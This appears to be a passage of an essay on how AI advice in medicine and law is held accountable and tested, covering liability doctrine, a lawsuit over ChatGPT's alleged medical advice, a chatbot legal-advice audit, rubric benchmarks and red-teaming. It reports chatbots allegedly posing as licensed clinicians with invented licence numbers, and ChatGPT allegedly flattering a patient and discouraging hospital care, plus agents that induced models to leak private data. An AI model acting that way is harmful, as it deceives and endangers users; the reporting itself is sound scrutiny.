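When David's doctor prescribes ramipril, her name goes on the prescription, so he knows whom to complain about. The General Medical Council licenses her and can have her suspended or struck off. She has to explain the treatment to David, and to a tribunal if he complains. If her carelessness injures him, he can sue her or the organisation she works for. British law requires her to have insurance or similar cover, so that he can collect damages she couldn't pay herself.

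These parts serve different purposes. Insurance would compensate David but wouldn't stop a dangerous doctor from prescribing, while striking her off would protect her next patient without compensating David. The mixed record of American malpractice trials suggests that these parts don't always work.

None of the parts is a property of an answer. Suppose David's doctor and a chatbot both write, "Stop taking ramipril today, and call an ambulance if your tongue or throat swells." A fair scorer must give both replies the same mark. But if the advice turned out to be careless, David would know what to do about the doctor and might have no idea what to do about the chatbot. A more accurate system would leave fewer patients in that position, but it wouldn't help those who were still in it.

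A scorer could check whether a reply contains a name, a licence number or a reason, but a system can make up all three. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals and invented a physician assistant's licence number, according to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A test that checked only for the presence of a licence number would pass such a reply. Somebody has to ask the licensing board whether the number is genuine and whether the board could revoke the licence.

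### When a professional uses the system

Responsibility is clearest when a professional consults an AI system and then advises the client herself. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by filing the invented cases and then defending them after others questioned whether they existed. In medicine, ArentFox Schiff warn that doctors who "rubber stamp" a system's assessments risk negligence claims, and that a hospital that authorises a tool takes on a duty to supervise it.

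Doctors seem to expect to be held responsible for a machine's advice. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians looked at a mock-up of the tool inside a patient-records system and talked through how they would use it. One said that if the tool missed something important, the doctor, not the tool or its developers, would be responsible for "killing a patient". Another said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

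The physicians had practical reasons for wanting to make the final decision. One pointed out that the drug that guidelines rank first may be useless to a patient who has early dementia and forgets to take it three times a day, or who has no car and struggles to reach the pharmacy. These facts often aren't in the chart.

But personal liability also made the physicians reluctant to use the tool properly. American records systems display warnings about especially dangerous drugs, and a doctor must click to confirm that she has read them. The system records the click, and by clicking she accepts responsibility for the risk. The physicians did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same effect. One wanted to correct the tool's advice for patients with certain combinations of illnesses, but worried about how a ticked feedback box would look in a lawsuit. Another would give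 the tool only text copied from the medical notes. If many doctors behaved this way, the developer would lose the corrections it needs to make the tool safer.

Liability may also discourage openness with patients. One physician did not want to tell them about the tool because doing so might suggest that a doctor is no better than a computer. ArentFox Schiff advises providers to disclose that they use AI and explain its limits.

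Mansi and colleagues' sample is small, and they found some of the physicians through their own contacts. Doctors' comments on a mock-up are also limited evidence of what they would do on a busy ward. A doctor who accepts responsibility for errors may still be a poor check on the system, because being accountable for an error doesn't ensure that she catches it. The health workers in Kano were responsible for their own care plans, yet they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's good suggestions.

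### When a company advises the public

A company can also answer for advice in the professional's place. A British firm that automates investment advice needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, which can withdraw it. Clients know the firm's name and can sue the firm. Medicine has fewer examples, though Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescribing pilot, has taken out malpractice insurance for its system.

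A company in this position cannot easily blame the machine. Yao describes a recent California law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system's autonomous operation is a defence in itself. A claimant must still prove the rest of her case.

Accountability therefore does not require a human adviser, but it works differently without one. A doctor can lose her licence and her livelihood, but a company can pay a fine, replace the model and carry on, and the people who decided to release it may face no consequences. The insurance risk is also different. An insurer that covers a thousand doctors expects them to make different mistakes at different times, whereas one faulty update could lead a system to give the same bad advice to thousands of clients in a week. Existing policies may not cover such claims, which is why ArentFox Schiff tell healthcare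 organisations to check theirs.

### When a company says it only gives information

Under OpenAI's terms of service, users rely on ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. On this view, the company supplies information and the user decides what to do with it.

American lawyers have long had to distinguish legal information from legal advice. Anyone may explain how foreclosure works, but in general only a licensed lawyer may tell a particular homeowner what to file. A nonlawyer who does so commits the unauthorised practice of law, and a court can fine him, jail him or order him to stop. But the homeowner generally cannot sue him for malpractice, because they never had a lawyer-client relationship. She may therefore have fewer ways to recover than if a careless lawyer had caused her the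 same harm.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (November 2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues tested whether chatbots give legal information without crossing into legal advice. They collected 65 court cases about unauthorised practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, and turned each into a short first-person story followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled on. In one Ohio case, a company had drafted a court document for a couple facing foreclosure, and later had to refund its $995 fee and stop advising Ohio residents. In the test version, the user describes the mortgage arrears, asks which documents to file, and then asks the chatbot to help write them and suggest legal authorities to cite.

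The researchers ran these conversations three times on each of 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, with and without the user's location, and collected 26,910 replies. They wrote a separate rubric for each request and had a language model apply it. In the Ohio case, describing the available defences in general terms counted as information, while naming the document this user should file counted as advice.

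It classified 58.4% of the replies as legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's models averaged 76.1%. Newer models gave advice significantly more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so 35.6 percentage points more often than its Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 came out before Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice. That change may explain much of the gap, but Fable 5 was also Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free one.

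About 81% of replies suggested seeing a lawyer or another source of help, and 61.5% did so firmly. OpenAI's chat-latest made any such suggestion in only 38.8% of its replies. Most models made the suggestion less often after the first exchange, with a median drop of 12.6 points. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer users to lawyers less often, but the evidence is weaker, since a trend that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

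Four practising lawyers then reviewed ten conversations each. They found the advice often incomplete and sometimes dangerous. Several current models gave homeowners ways to stop a forced sale without checking whether they could afford to keep the house. One older model drafted a threat to report an insurer to its regulator, which the reviewing lawyer thought might count as extortion. When advising people hurt in car accidents, chatbots also omitted questions about neurological injuries, which clients tend to overlook when they have broken bones.

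The researchers wrote the requests specifically to invite forbidden help, so the 58.4% figure does not show how often ordinary users receive legal advice. It is also an average across very small, obsolete models and current ones. The model judge agreed only moderately with each of two human markers (about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the humans agreed with each other at 0.78. Some rubrics were also strict. Offering the Ohio couple a template counted as advice, although American courts have generally allowed people to sell blank legal forms.

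A score of zero would not necessarily be good for the public either, because a chatbot could achieve it by refusing to help a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on unauthorised practice restricts competition, that lawyers file more of the complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. They did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help. Their legal finding that chatbots regularly do what courts have forbidden nonlawyers to do is much better supported than any conclusion about whether people would be better off without chatbots.

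The audit also shows that accountability depends mostly on who gives the advice, rather than on its text. The researchers instructed the model judge to treat every chatbot as a nonlawyer. If a licensed Ohio lawyer had sent the couple the same draft, it would have been lawful, and they could have sued her if it was careless. It also matters who asks the questions. An immigration lawyer has to ask whether her client has overstayed a visa, and the client's answer is confidential. Several chatbots asked users about past deportations, but a user who replies to a chatbot has no such protection. A good test of legal advice should reward systems for asking about the facts, but it would reward this question whether a lawyer or a chatbot asked it.

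### Winters v. OpenAI

A California case will test the information-only position in medicine. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, and no court has yet tested it.

Winters had a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis, and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, mainly to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Winters alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as he used it more. By March 2025 it was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

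In June 2025 he had two dizzy spells, the second while preaching. An emergency crew then examined him and told him he appeared stable. At home, ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner. It allegedly told him that he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. When he was lying on the floor, too dizzy to walk, he sent it a photograph showing the distance to his chair, and it explained how to scoot back.

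According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT also drew on his faith, telling him that when he stood again it would be because he had been "faithful in the recliner". He wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. ChatGPT allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave" and physiologically sound. In another exchange, it suggested he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious.

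On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous, Winters called an ambulance. He had a pulmonary embolism, with large blood clots in both lungs, and nearly died. His doctors thought the clots had formed because he had moved so little. One wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. Even after the embolism, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to skip the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended and told him that the opinion of his wife, a registered nurse, might not be safe for him. Winters says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

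ArentFox Schiff count eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, practising medicine without a licence, breach of California's new rules on AI in healthcare, violation of a constitutional right to privacy and "mental autonomy", and negligence by Altman personally. Some rely on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a court presume carelessness when a defendant has broken a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* also lists a claim under California's unfair competition law. None of the listed claims is for medical malpractice, though one of Winters's lawyers told CBS News that ChatGPT would be guilty of malpractice if it were a physician.

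Besides damages, Winters wants the court to require that ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or treat anyone and that it end conversations in medical emergencies. He also asks the court to order GPT-4o destroyed or ban OpenAI from offering it, and to pause ChatGPT Health, the company's newer health product, until independent auditors have examined it.

OpenAI has so far answered mainly through the press. A spokesman told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He said AI can help people find clearer information and prepare for appointments, and that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone when someone's care goes wrong. The company also said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. Newer models may well be better at this,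 but that has little bearing on what GPT-4o told Winters in 2025.

ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has since joined the case to a group of other suits against OpenAI. A Superior Court judge had set up the group in February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Published reports of the Winters case mention neither a formal answer from OpenAI nor a ruling on any of the claims.

Both sides have difficulties. Winters's lawyers chose their quotations from several hundred messages, and OpenAI can point to the early disclaimers, the emergency crew's opinion and the friends who urged him to go to hospital. Causation is also complicated. His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused the dizziness in June. If so, the recliner cannot have caused those first clots, and his better argument may be that ChatGPT kept him from a doctor who would have found them. But if the quotations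 are accurate, ChatGPT applied medicine to one man's symptoms and told him what to do, which is hard to describe as giving general information.

The case also shows why a disclaimer in a test reply proves little about later conversations. ChatGPT's reply about the numb thigh would probably have passed a test for safe medical information. Winters alleges that the replies got worse over months of use, and the audit's finding that legal referrals drop after a single exchange makes this more believable. Even without long conversations, disclaimers have become rarer. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* reports that the share of AI medical replies with a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

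### Whose care should a court expect?

If Winters's negligence claims go ahead, a court will have to decide which standard to judge OpenAI's conduct by. Bryan Choi, a law professor, discusses the options in *AI Malpractice* (2024). Under the ordinary standard, a jury asks whether the developer acted reasonably. Under a professional standard, the answer depends largely on whether the developer followed the customary practice of competent developers.

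The choice between an ordinary and a professional standard could decide a case. OpenAI described many of ChatGPT's risks in a paper in March 2023. Crootof suggests that a jury applying the ordinary standard could find that the company had foreseen the harm and done too little to prevent it. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it does more than most of its competitors.

Choi thinks a professional standard suits work that meets three conditions: it demands judgment under substantial uncertainty, it causes some serious harm even when done well, and it provides a service society cannot do without. He finds that AI development meets the first two but, as of 2024, not yet the third. For now he prefers strict liability, under which developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, and Crootof agrees.

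Crootof has two reservations about Choi's test. It relies on vague words such as "substantial", "serious" and "essential", and because judges rather than juries choose the standard, an early mistake could become a precedent that is hard to undo. She also sees no need to choose one standard for everything, since a court could apply a professional standard to some of a developer's decisions and ordinary care to others. Choi's third condition is already harder to apply than it was in 2024. EMARKETER cites OpenAI's figure that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask about health each week, which makes the service popular but not necessarily essential.

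The professional standard in this debate is that of a competent AI developer, not a competent doctor. A company could follow the best engineering practice in its industry and still release a system whose advice no responsible doctor would defend. The two standards may also differ less than Choi and Crootof assume, because American medical law itself now gives less weight to custom.

Each standard would give a company's test results a different role.

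| Basis of liability | What the claimant must show, besides harm | What good test results would do for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would | Help show care, though a jury could find the tests inadequate |
| Professional negligence, judged by developers' practice | The company fell below competent practice among developers | Help a great deal if competent developers rely on the same tests |
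| Defective design, under California law | Either the product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or its design caused the harm, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | Help the company prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, but less on what users expect |
| Strict liability without a defect | The system caused the harm | Nothing, unless they bear on causation |

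A legislature could change the last column by creating a safe harbour for developers that pass a stated test.

Product liability has an advantage for Winters: he would not have to show that a chatbot is a doctor. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal court in Florida let a product claim proceed in 2025 without finally deciding liability. OpenAI disputes the theory, and Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argued in other Florida cases in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. Escher and colleagues note that the company argues ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". A court could accept both arguments, since they answer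 different legal questions. A client could then sue over neither a defective product nor an unlicensed adviser, and would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence or consumer law. Eight state attorneys general took another approach in October 2026, each suing OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing vulnerable users to serious risks, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

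Yao proposes an AI-specific standard, the "Reasonable Agent". It would require a developer to build a system that checks its actions against its assigned limits, discloses what it has and lacks information about, confirms important steps with the user, and keeps logs that an investigator can use. When a person follows a plan the system devised, as Winters says he did, Yao would also draw on the law of professional malpractice. Developers could test much of this in advance, but a court would still have to decide how much checking, disclosure, confirmation and logging is enough.

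No American court had stated a "reasonable AI system" standard when the Petrie-Flom Center looked in spring 2026, and none of the later cases described here appears to have produced one. Until a court does, a client in Winters's position has to establish what kind of thing a chatbot is before anyone considers whether a competent doctor would have sent him to hospital.

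## Do rubrics, simulated clients and expert judges come closer?

Researchers have built tests that resemble professional work more closely than questions with one accepted answer do. Most of them score free-text replies against long lists of criteria, and some make the system question a patient first. These tests catch faults that an answer key misses, but most still give the system facts that somebody else has chosen.

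### HealthBench

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a free-text answer. The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker, with 48,562 criteria for scoring the model's reply. The 262 physicians who helped build it had practised in 60 countries. Their criteria cover behaviour that an answer key usually ignores, such as asking for missing facts, admitting uncertainty and sending emergencies to hospital. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClinConsensus* that language models generated most of the conversations.

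Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward things the reply should do, and negative points penalise things it should not. A model judge reads the reply and decides, for each criterion separately, whether the reply meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula for one conversation:

*s* = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ) ÷ *W*

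Here *m* is the number of criteria, *w* is the point value of a criterion, *z* is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of the positive point values. The overall score is the average of *s* across all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

Suppose a physician had written a rubric for David's week-six message, in which he asked for more ramipril and mentioned his swollen lip. Suppose also that a system renewed the prescription and wrote a friendly, thorough reply.

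| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells David to stop taking ramipril | +10 | No | 0 |
| Tells him to call an ambulance if his tongue or throat swells | +9 | Yes | 9 |
| Asks whether he has had trouble breathing | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Arranges a blood-pressure check | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Reminds him to avoid ibuprofen | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says the swelling is certainly harmless | −10 | No | 0 |

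The reply earns 30 of a possible 40 points, so it scores 75%, even though David goes on taking a drug that could close his throat. If a doctor had sent this reply, the five things she did well would not help her much in court. The rubric lets points for one criterion make up for points lost on another. Plain language and a blood-pressure check are together worth as much as stopping the drug.

Averaging then hides the omission further. If the reply had been perfect, the overall score across 5,000 conversations would have been 0.005 percentage points higher. A developer with the detailed results can still find the failure by listing every reply that missed a ten-point criterion, but someone who sees only the published score cannot. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, makes a similar criticism of HealthBench, noting that scores fell by a third when researchers looked at worst-case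 performance.

*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench sets its weights by hand without explaining why one criterion deserves more points than another. It instead derives criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the weights easier to defend, but guidelines also differ, for example on whether to stop ramipril after a poor kidney result.

### Doctors' own scores

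HealthBench has no natural pass mark. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, 0.0% on a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, and 88.7% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. On the same three measures, o3 scored 59.8%, 31.6% and 92.8%. A developer could describe either model as nearly perfect or rather poor by choosing which figure to quote.

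Those models are now old. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions and adjusts scores for the length of the reply. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed GPT-5.4 at 48.1 out of 100, ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59 and the highest entry at 62.7. OpenAI still runs HealthBench on its latest models, but the results depend on configuring the evaluation correctly. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected Astra's HealthBench figures nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

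The typical score of competent doctors could in principle serve as the missing pass mark, since a system that reached it would have matched them on this test. But physicians' answers score only 43.7 on Wizwand's list, below both OpenAI systems. National Law Review reports that physicians who wrote replies for the original HealthBench without AI also did worse than the most advanced models of the time.

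The Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus shows the same thing in more detail. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria on average.

This is probably both because the models are more thorough than doctors, which fits the diagnostic results that Berz collected, and because rubrics reward completeness, while a busy doctor answering a colleague writes only three lines about what matters. These doctors were presumably competent, so a rubric on which they miss two-thirds of the criteria doesn't measure the minimum the law requires. A system could beat their average and still omit something they all would have mentioned.

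Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid giving credit for scattered good points. Since the doctors had met about ten criteria per case, a reply that meets fewer than ten earns nothing. A reply that meets ten earns 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21, up to full credit at 30. The best of 11 models, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% under this rule. Scores were low partly because the researchers had removed cases that earlier models handled well. Across all the models, replies met 60% of general criteria, such as communicating clearly or including a disclaimer, but only 39% of those about the particular patient.

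The threshold exposes vague replies but would not catch the one about David's lip. A reply that met 29 of the 30 criteria and missed only "stop taking ramipril" would earn 20/21, or 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to later work. A simpler remedy is to make a few criteria compulsory, so that missing any of them fails the reply. The physician who writes the rubric then has to foresee which omissions could be dangerous, and this is easier for a known side effect than for an unusual combination of illnesses.

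### When physicians mark the same reply

Rubrics also depend on markers agreeing about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians marked the same reply against the same criterion, and the markers disagreed in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's model judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

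Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely reduce the variation in marks, because differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular combination of reply, criterion and physician, and almost nothing the researchers measured could predict it.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the patient had left something out or written ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where the conversation contained no uncertainty. They disagreed most on criteria about asking for more context, splitting in 30.0% of cases.

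Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling in the missing information so that physicians will agree more often. This would make the scores more reliable, but only modestly, since uncertainty from missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It would also remove the work that distinguishes Anna from Ben. A court most needs physicians' opinion on what an adviser should have done with an incomplete case, and physicians agree less about replies to those cases than about replies to complete ones.

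### Rating each possible action for harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) replaced points with an estimate of how badly the patient could be hurt. The study used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models suggested both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case, and physicians reduced the suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or sending the patient to an emergency department.

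A panel of 29 physicians then rated the actions, with three physicians independently rating each one. On their nine-point scale, a low rating meant the action would do more harm than good, a middle rating meant the balance was uncertain, and a high rating meant leaving the action out would harm the patient. The panel also judged how severe each harm would be. An error counted as severe only if all three raters thought so.

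This method fits *Bolam* better than a rubric does. The middle of the scale leaves room for practices that some competent doctors would follow and others would not, and a single strict rater cannot turn a disputed choice into a severe error. The raters' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. (HealthBench's physicians had to choose between yes and no, so their lower agreement is not directly comparable.)

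Three raters still cannot represent a whole profession. A panel of three would probably have missed the handful of surgeons whose practice the court accepted in *De Freitas*. Wu and colleagues also dropped a case if any reviewing specialist rejected it or its recommendations, which probably removed some of the disputes that courts find hardest.

The weakest of 31 models made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the strongest in about 9%. About three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these errors. Reassuring every patient and doing nothing else would have produced a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models.

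Models with a moderate level of restraint were the safest. Those that most strictly avoided doubtful recommendations tended to leave out necessary ones too. Results on other benchmarks also predicted safety poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation in safety unexplained.

Wu and colleagues gave 30 of the cases to ten specialists in internal medicine, who could search the internet but not use AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points higher than theirs. This is better evidence for the models than a rubric score, because the panel had rated the consequences of each action rather than the completeness of a reply. It supports the critic who thinks a court should care about results, at least for questions one doctor asks another.

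Doctors write those questions in their own words after examining the patient. Reviewers also added missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of the cases. The model replies only once, and nobody asks the patient what she wants. This method might have missed the problem in Mrs Montgomery's case, since three obstetricians might have rated silence about shoulder dystocia as acceptable.

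### Actors and simulated patients

Medical schools have long tested how students gather the facts before a case is written up. In an objective structured clinical examination, which Harden and Gleeson described in 1979, students move between timed stations. At some stations, an actor plays a patient from a script while an examiner marks a checklist. The actor playing the vomiting man mentions his skipped insulin only if the student asks about illnesses or medicines. A student who never asks fails that part of the station, even if she knows a lot about ketoacidosis.

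AI researchers have adapted this examination in several ways. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) evaluates systems that can see and hear the patient. Its case-specific criteria cover the questions the system asks, the warning signs it notices, and how it guides a patient through a physical examination at home. Every consultation is also rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and empathy.

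*PatientAgentBench* (2026) generates a patient profile and a scenario instead of using actors, and a panel of model judges replaces human examiners. The panel scores the conversation against 102 criteria in six groups, on a five-point scale where 3 is a pass. When a group of criteria does not apply to a conversation, the system receives a 4 for that group. An average that includes those automatic 4s would give the system credit for skills the conversation did not test.

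Simulations can check records too. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test with 100 cases from 21 specialties and 670 checkpoints. The system being tested works inside a patient-records system. A program verifies what it changed in the record, and a rubric covers its reasoning and documentation. This tests some of the work that David's doctor did in week two, which no score for a single reply could capture.

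A simulation like this is the best available test of whether a system asks good questions, because the facts are set before the conversation and the system has to find them. But the scriptwriter decided which facts matter, and an actor with a script doesn't forget them, feel embarrassed or lie to get a prescription. Patients simulated by language models tend to be even more cooperative. In Bean and colleagues' trial, members of the public did badly with models that could produce the right answer, so success with a simulated patient is weak evidence of how the public would do.

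Medical students also work under supervision for years before and after they pass such an examination, and examiners never have to rely on the actors alone. A company that releases a chatbot after testing it on simulated patients usually has no equivalent period of supervised work to rely on.

### Cases that change

Another weakness of any fixed set of scripts or questions is that developers can train their systems on it, deliberately or by accident. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) tested 15 models by red-teaming, in which testers actively look for ways to make a system fail. The testers were AI agents that automatically altered medical cases during the test, and the researchers validated the method against board-certified clinicians.

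The models' median accuracy was above 80% on a standard set of medical exam questions. When the agents altered questions that models had answered correctly, the models failed 94% of them. On HealthBench conversations, leading models failed more than 70% of the time. The agents also got models to leak private information in 86% of scenarios and, by introducing biased suggestions, to change their recommendations in 81% of fairness tests.

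MCML (2026), the German research centre where several of the researchers work, concludes that high scores on fixed medical exams are "an illusion". This overstates the results, because the agents were searching for changes that would break a correct answer. The 94% is therefore closer to a worst case than to the failure rate an ordinary patient would face. A skilled barrister could probably also lead many doctors into a mistake if she could keep rewording the question. Researchers would have to test doctors on the same altered cases to determine whether the models were unreasonably easy to mislead.

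The study does give good reason to distrust a pass on questions that a system may have seen before. It also suggests that test authors should make changes a competent doctor would ignore, such as adding an irrelevant detail about the patient's job, and check that the system's answer stays the same. They can do this without deciding which of several treatments is best, as long as doctors agree that the change is irrelevant. The opposite check is just as useful, because some small changes, such as one skipped dose of insulin, should change the advice completely.

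### Can a model judge what is reasonable?

Most of these tests would be too expensive without model judges. So far the judges have mainly answered narrow questions, such as whether a reply tells the patient to stop a drug, and they do this fairly well. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' marks and compared it with two groups of physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the two groups averaged 0.83, while the groups' agreement with each other was 0.77. GPT-5.1, used without this training, was much stricter than either group. It judged that replies met 37% of the criteria, compared with 51% and 54% for the physicians. A developer could therefore raise a system's score considerably just by changing the judge.

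Whether conduct was reasonable is a broader question. Patel and colleagues studied reasonable quantities by asking each model 25 questions, twenty times each. About half of the people they surveyed gave a reasonable quantity, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were broadly similar to the people's reasonable answers, but the distributions differed detectably on 23 of the 25 questions. Four of those differences were very large, and some of the medians were far apart.

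| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to remove them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for trial on a criminal charge | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on additional safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues see a lean towards governments and companies in the models' answers, though they call for more research. The answers may sometimes simply reflect the law more closely. For example, American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone, and most of the models' answers about a landlord's notice were 24 hours, which several American states use. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people.

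The uniformity matters more for professional advice. A model judge that consistently favours one treatment may mark down a doctor who chose another that *Bolam* allows, even though its consistency makes it look reliable. Adding models to the panel would help only if their judgments differed in the way doctors' do.

MedHELM, a collection of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues (2026), uses a jury of several models. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the jury was more consistent than the clinicians rather than wiser. Neither result shows how a model would rule on breach. A more direct test would give model judges the evidence from negligence cases decided too recently to be in their training data, and compare their findings with the courts'. Even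 then, a model could learn to predict courts' decisions without giving reasons that would stand up on appeal.

### A blind panel with the whole file

To imitate a court as closely as possible, a developer could have human experts judge complete files. Suppose the developer collects the files of 300 clients, half advised by its system and half by human professionals. Each file contains the conversation, the notes and any follow-up. The developer removes the advisers' identities and the outcome, then gives each file to five practitioners in the same field, who decide whether a competent colleague could have acted as the adviser did.

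This closely resembles the expert evidence in a negligence case, and in some ways improves on it. The experts don't know how things turned out, so they cannot judge with hindsight, and nobody has hired them to support one side. The company can also choose files at random, whereas a court sees only clients who were unhappy enough to sue. Ben's lucky client would never have sued him, but the panel could be given her file, which would show that he had asked her nothing.

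The company would have to choose the voting rule carefully, because a majority vote would have condemned the decision not to intubate in *Bolitho*, a decision the courts accepted. Each expert should therefore say whether the conduct was defensible, not whether she would have done the same, and somebody should check whether the minority's reasons withstand logical analysis. For questions about disclosure, the company would need people who are not professionals, because the patient's view of a risk is decisive under *Montgomery*. A panel of obstetricians alone might repeat the Scottish courts' mistake.

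Disagreement among experts would limit what the panel could establish about a single file. Physicians who review malpractice claims often disagree with one another, and some experts judge the same case differently the second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous. Using more experts per file would average out some of this variation, but not disagreements of principle.

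Comparing the human and machine figures would be more reliable than using either alone. If the panel faults 12% of the human files and 8% of the system's, it matters much less whether the experts were too strict, because they were equally strict with both. This only works if they don't guess which files came from a machine. Language models write long, tidy replies, and an experienced doctor would probably recognise them. An editor could rewrite both sets in the same style, but the panel could then no longer judge whether the client would have understood the original.

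Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If each expert spends an hour on a file, the panel needs 1,500 hours, or £150,000 at £100 an hour. Good rubrics also take a lot of expert time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each ClinConsensus case and another 2 to 4 hours checking it, which comes to at least 34,000 hours for the whole benchmark. But a developer can reuse a rubric on every new model, whereas the panel's findings apply only to the advice it read. A company could reasonably convene a panel before a major release, but not for every update. It could also train a model judge on the panel's decisions and use that between releases, though this would introduce the uniformity that Patel and colleagues found.

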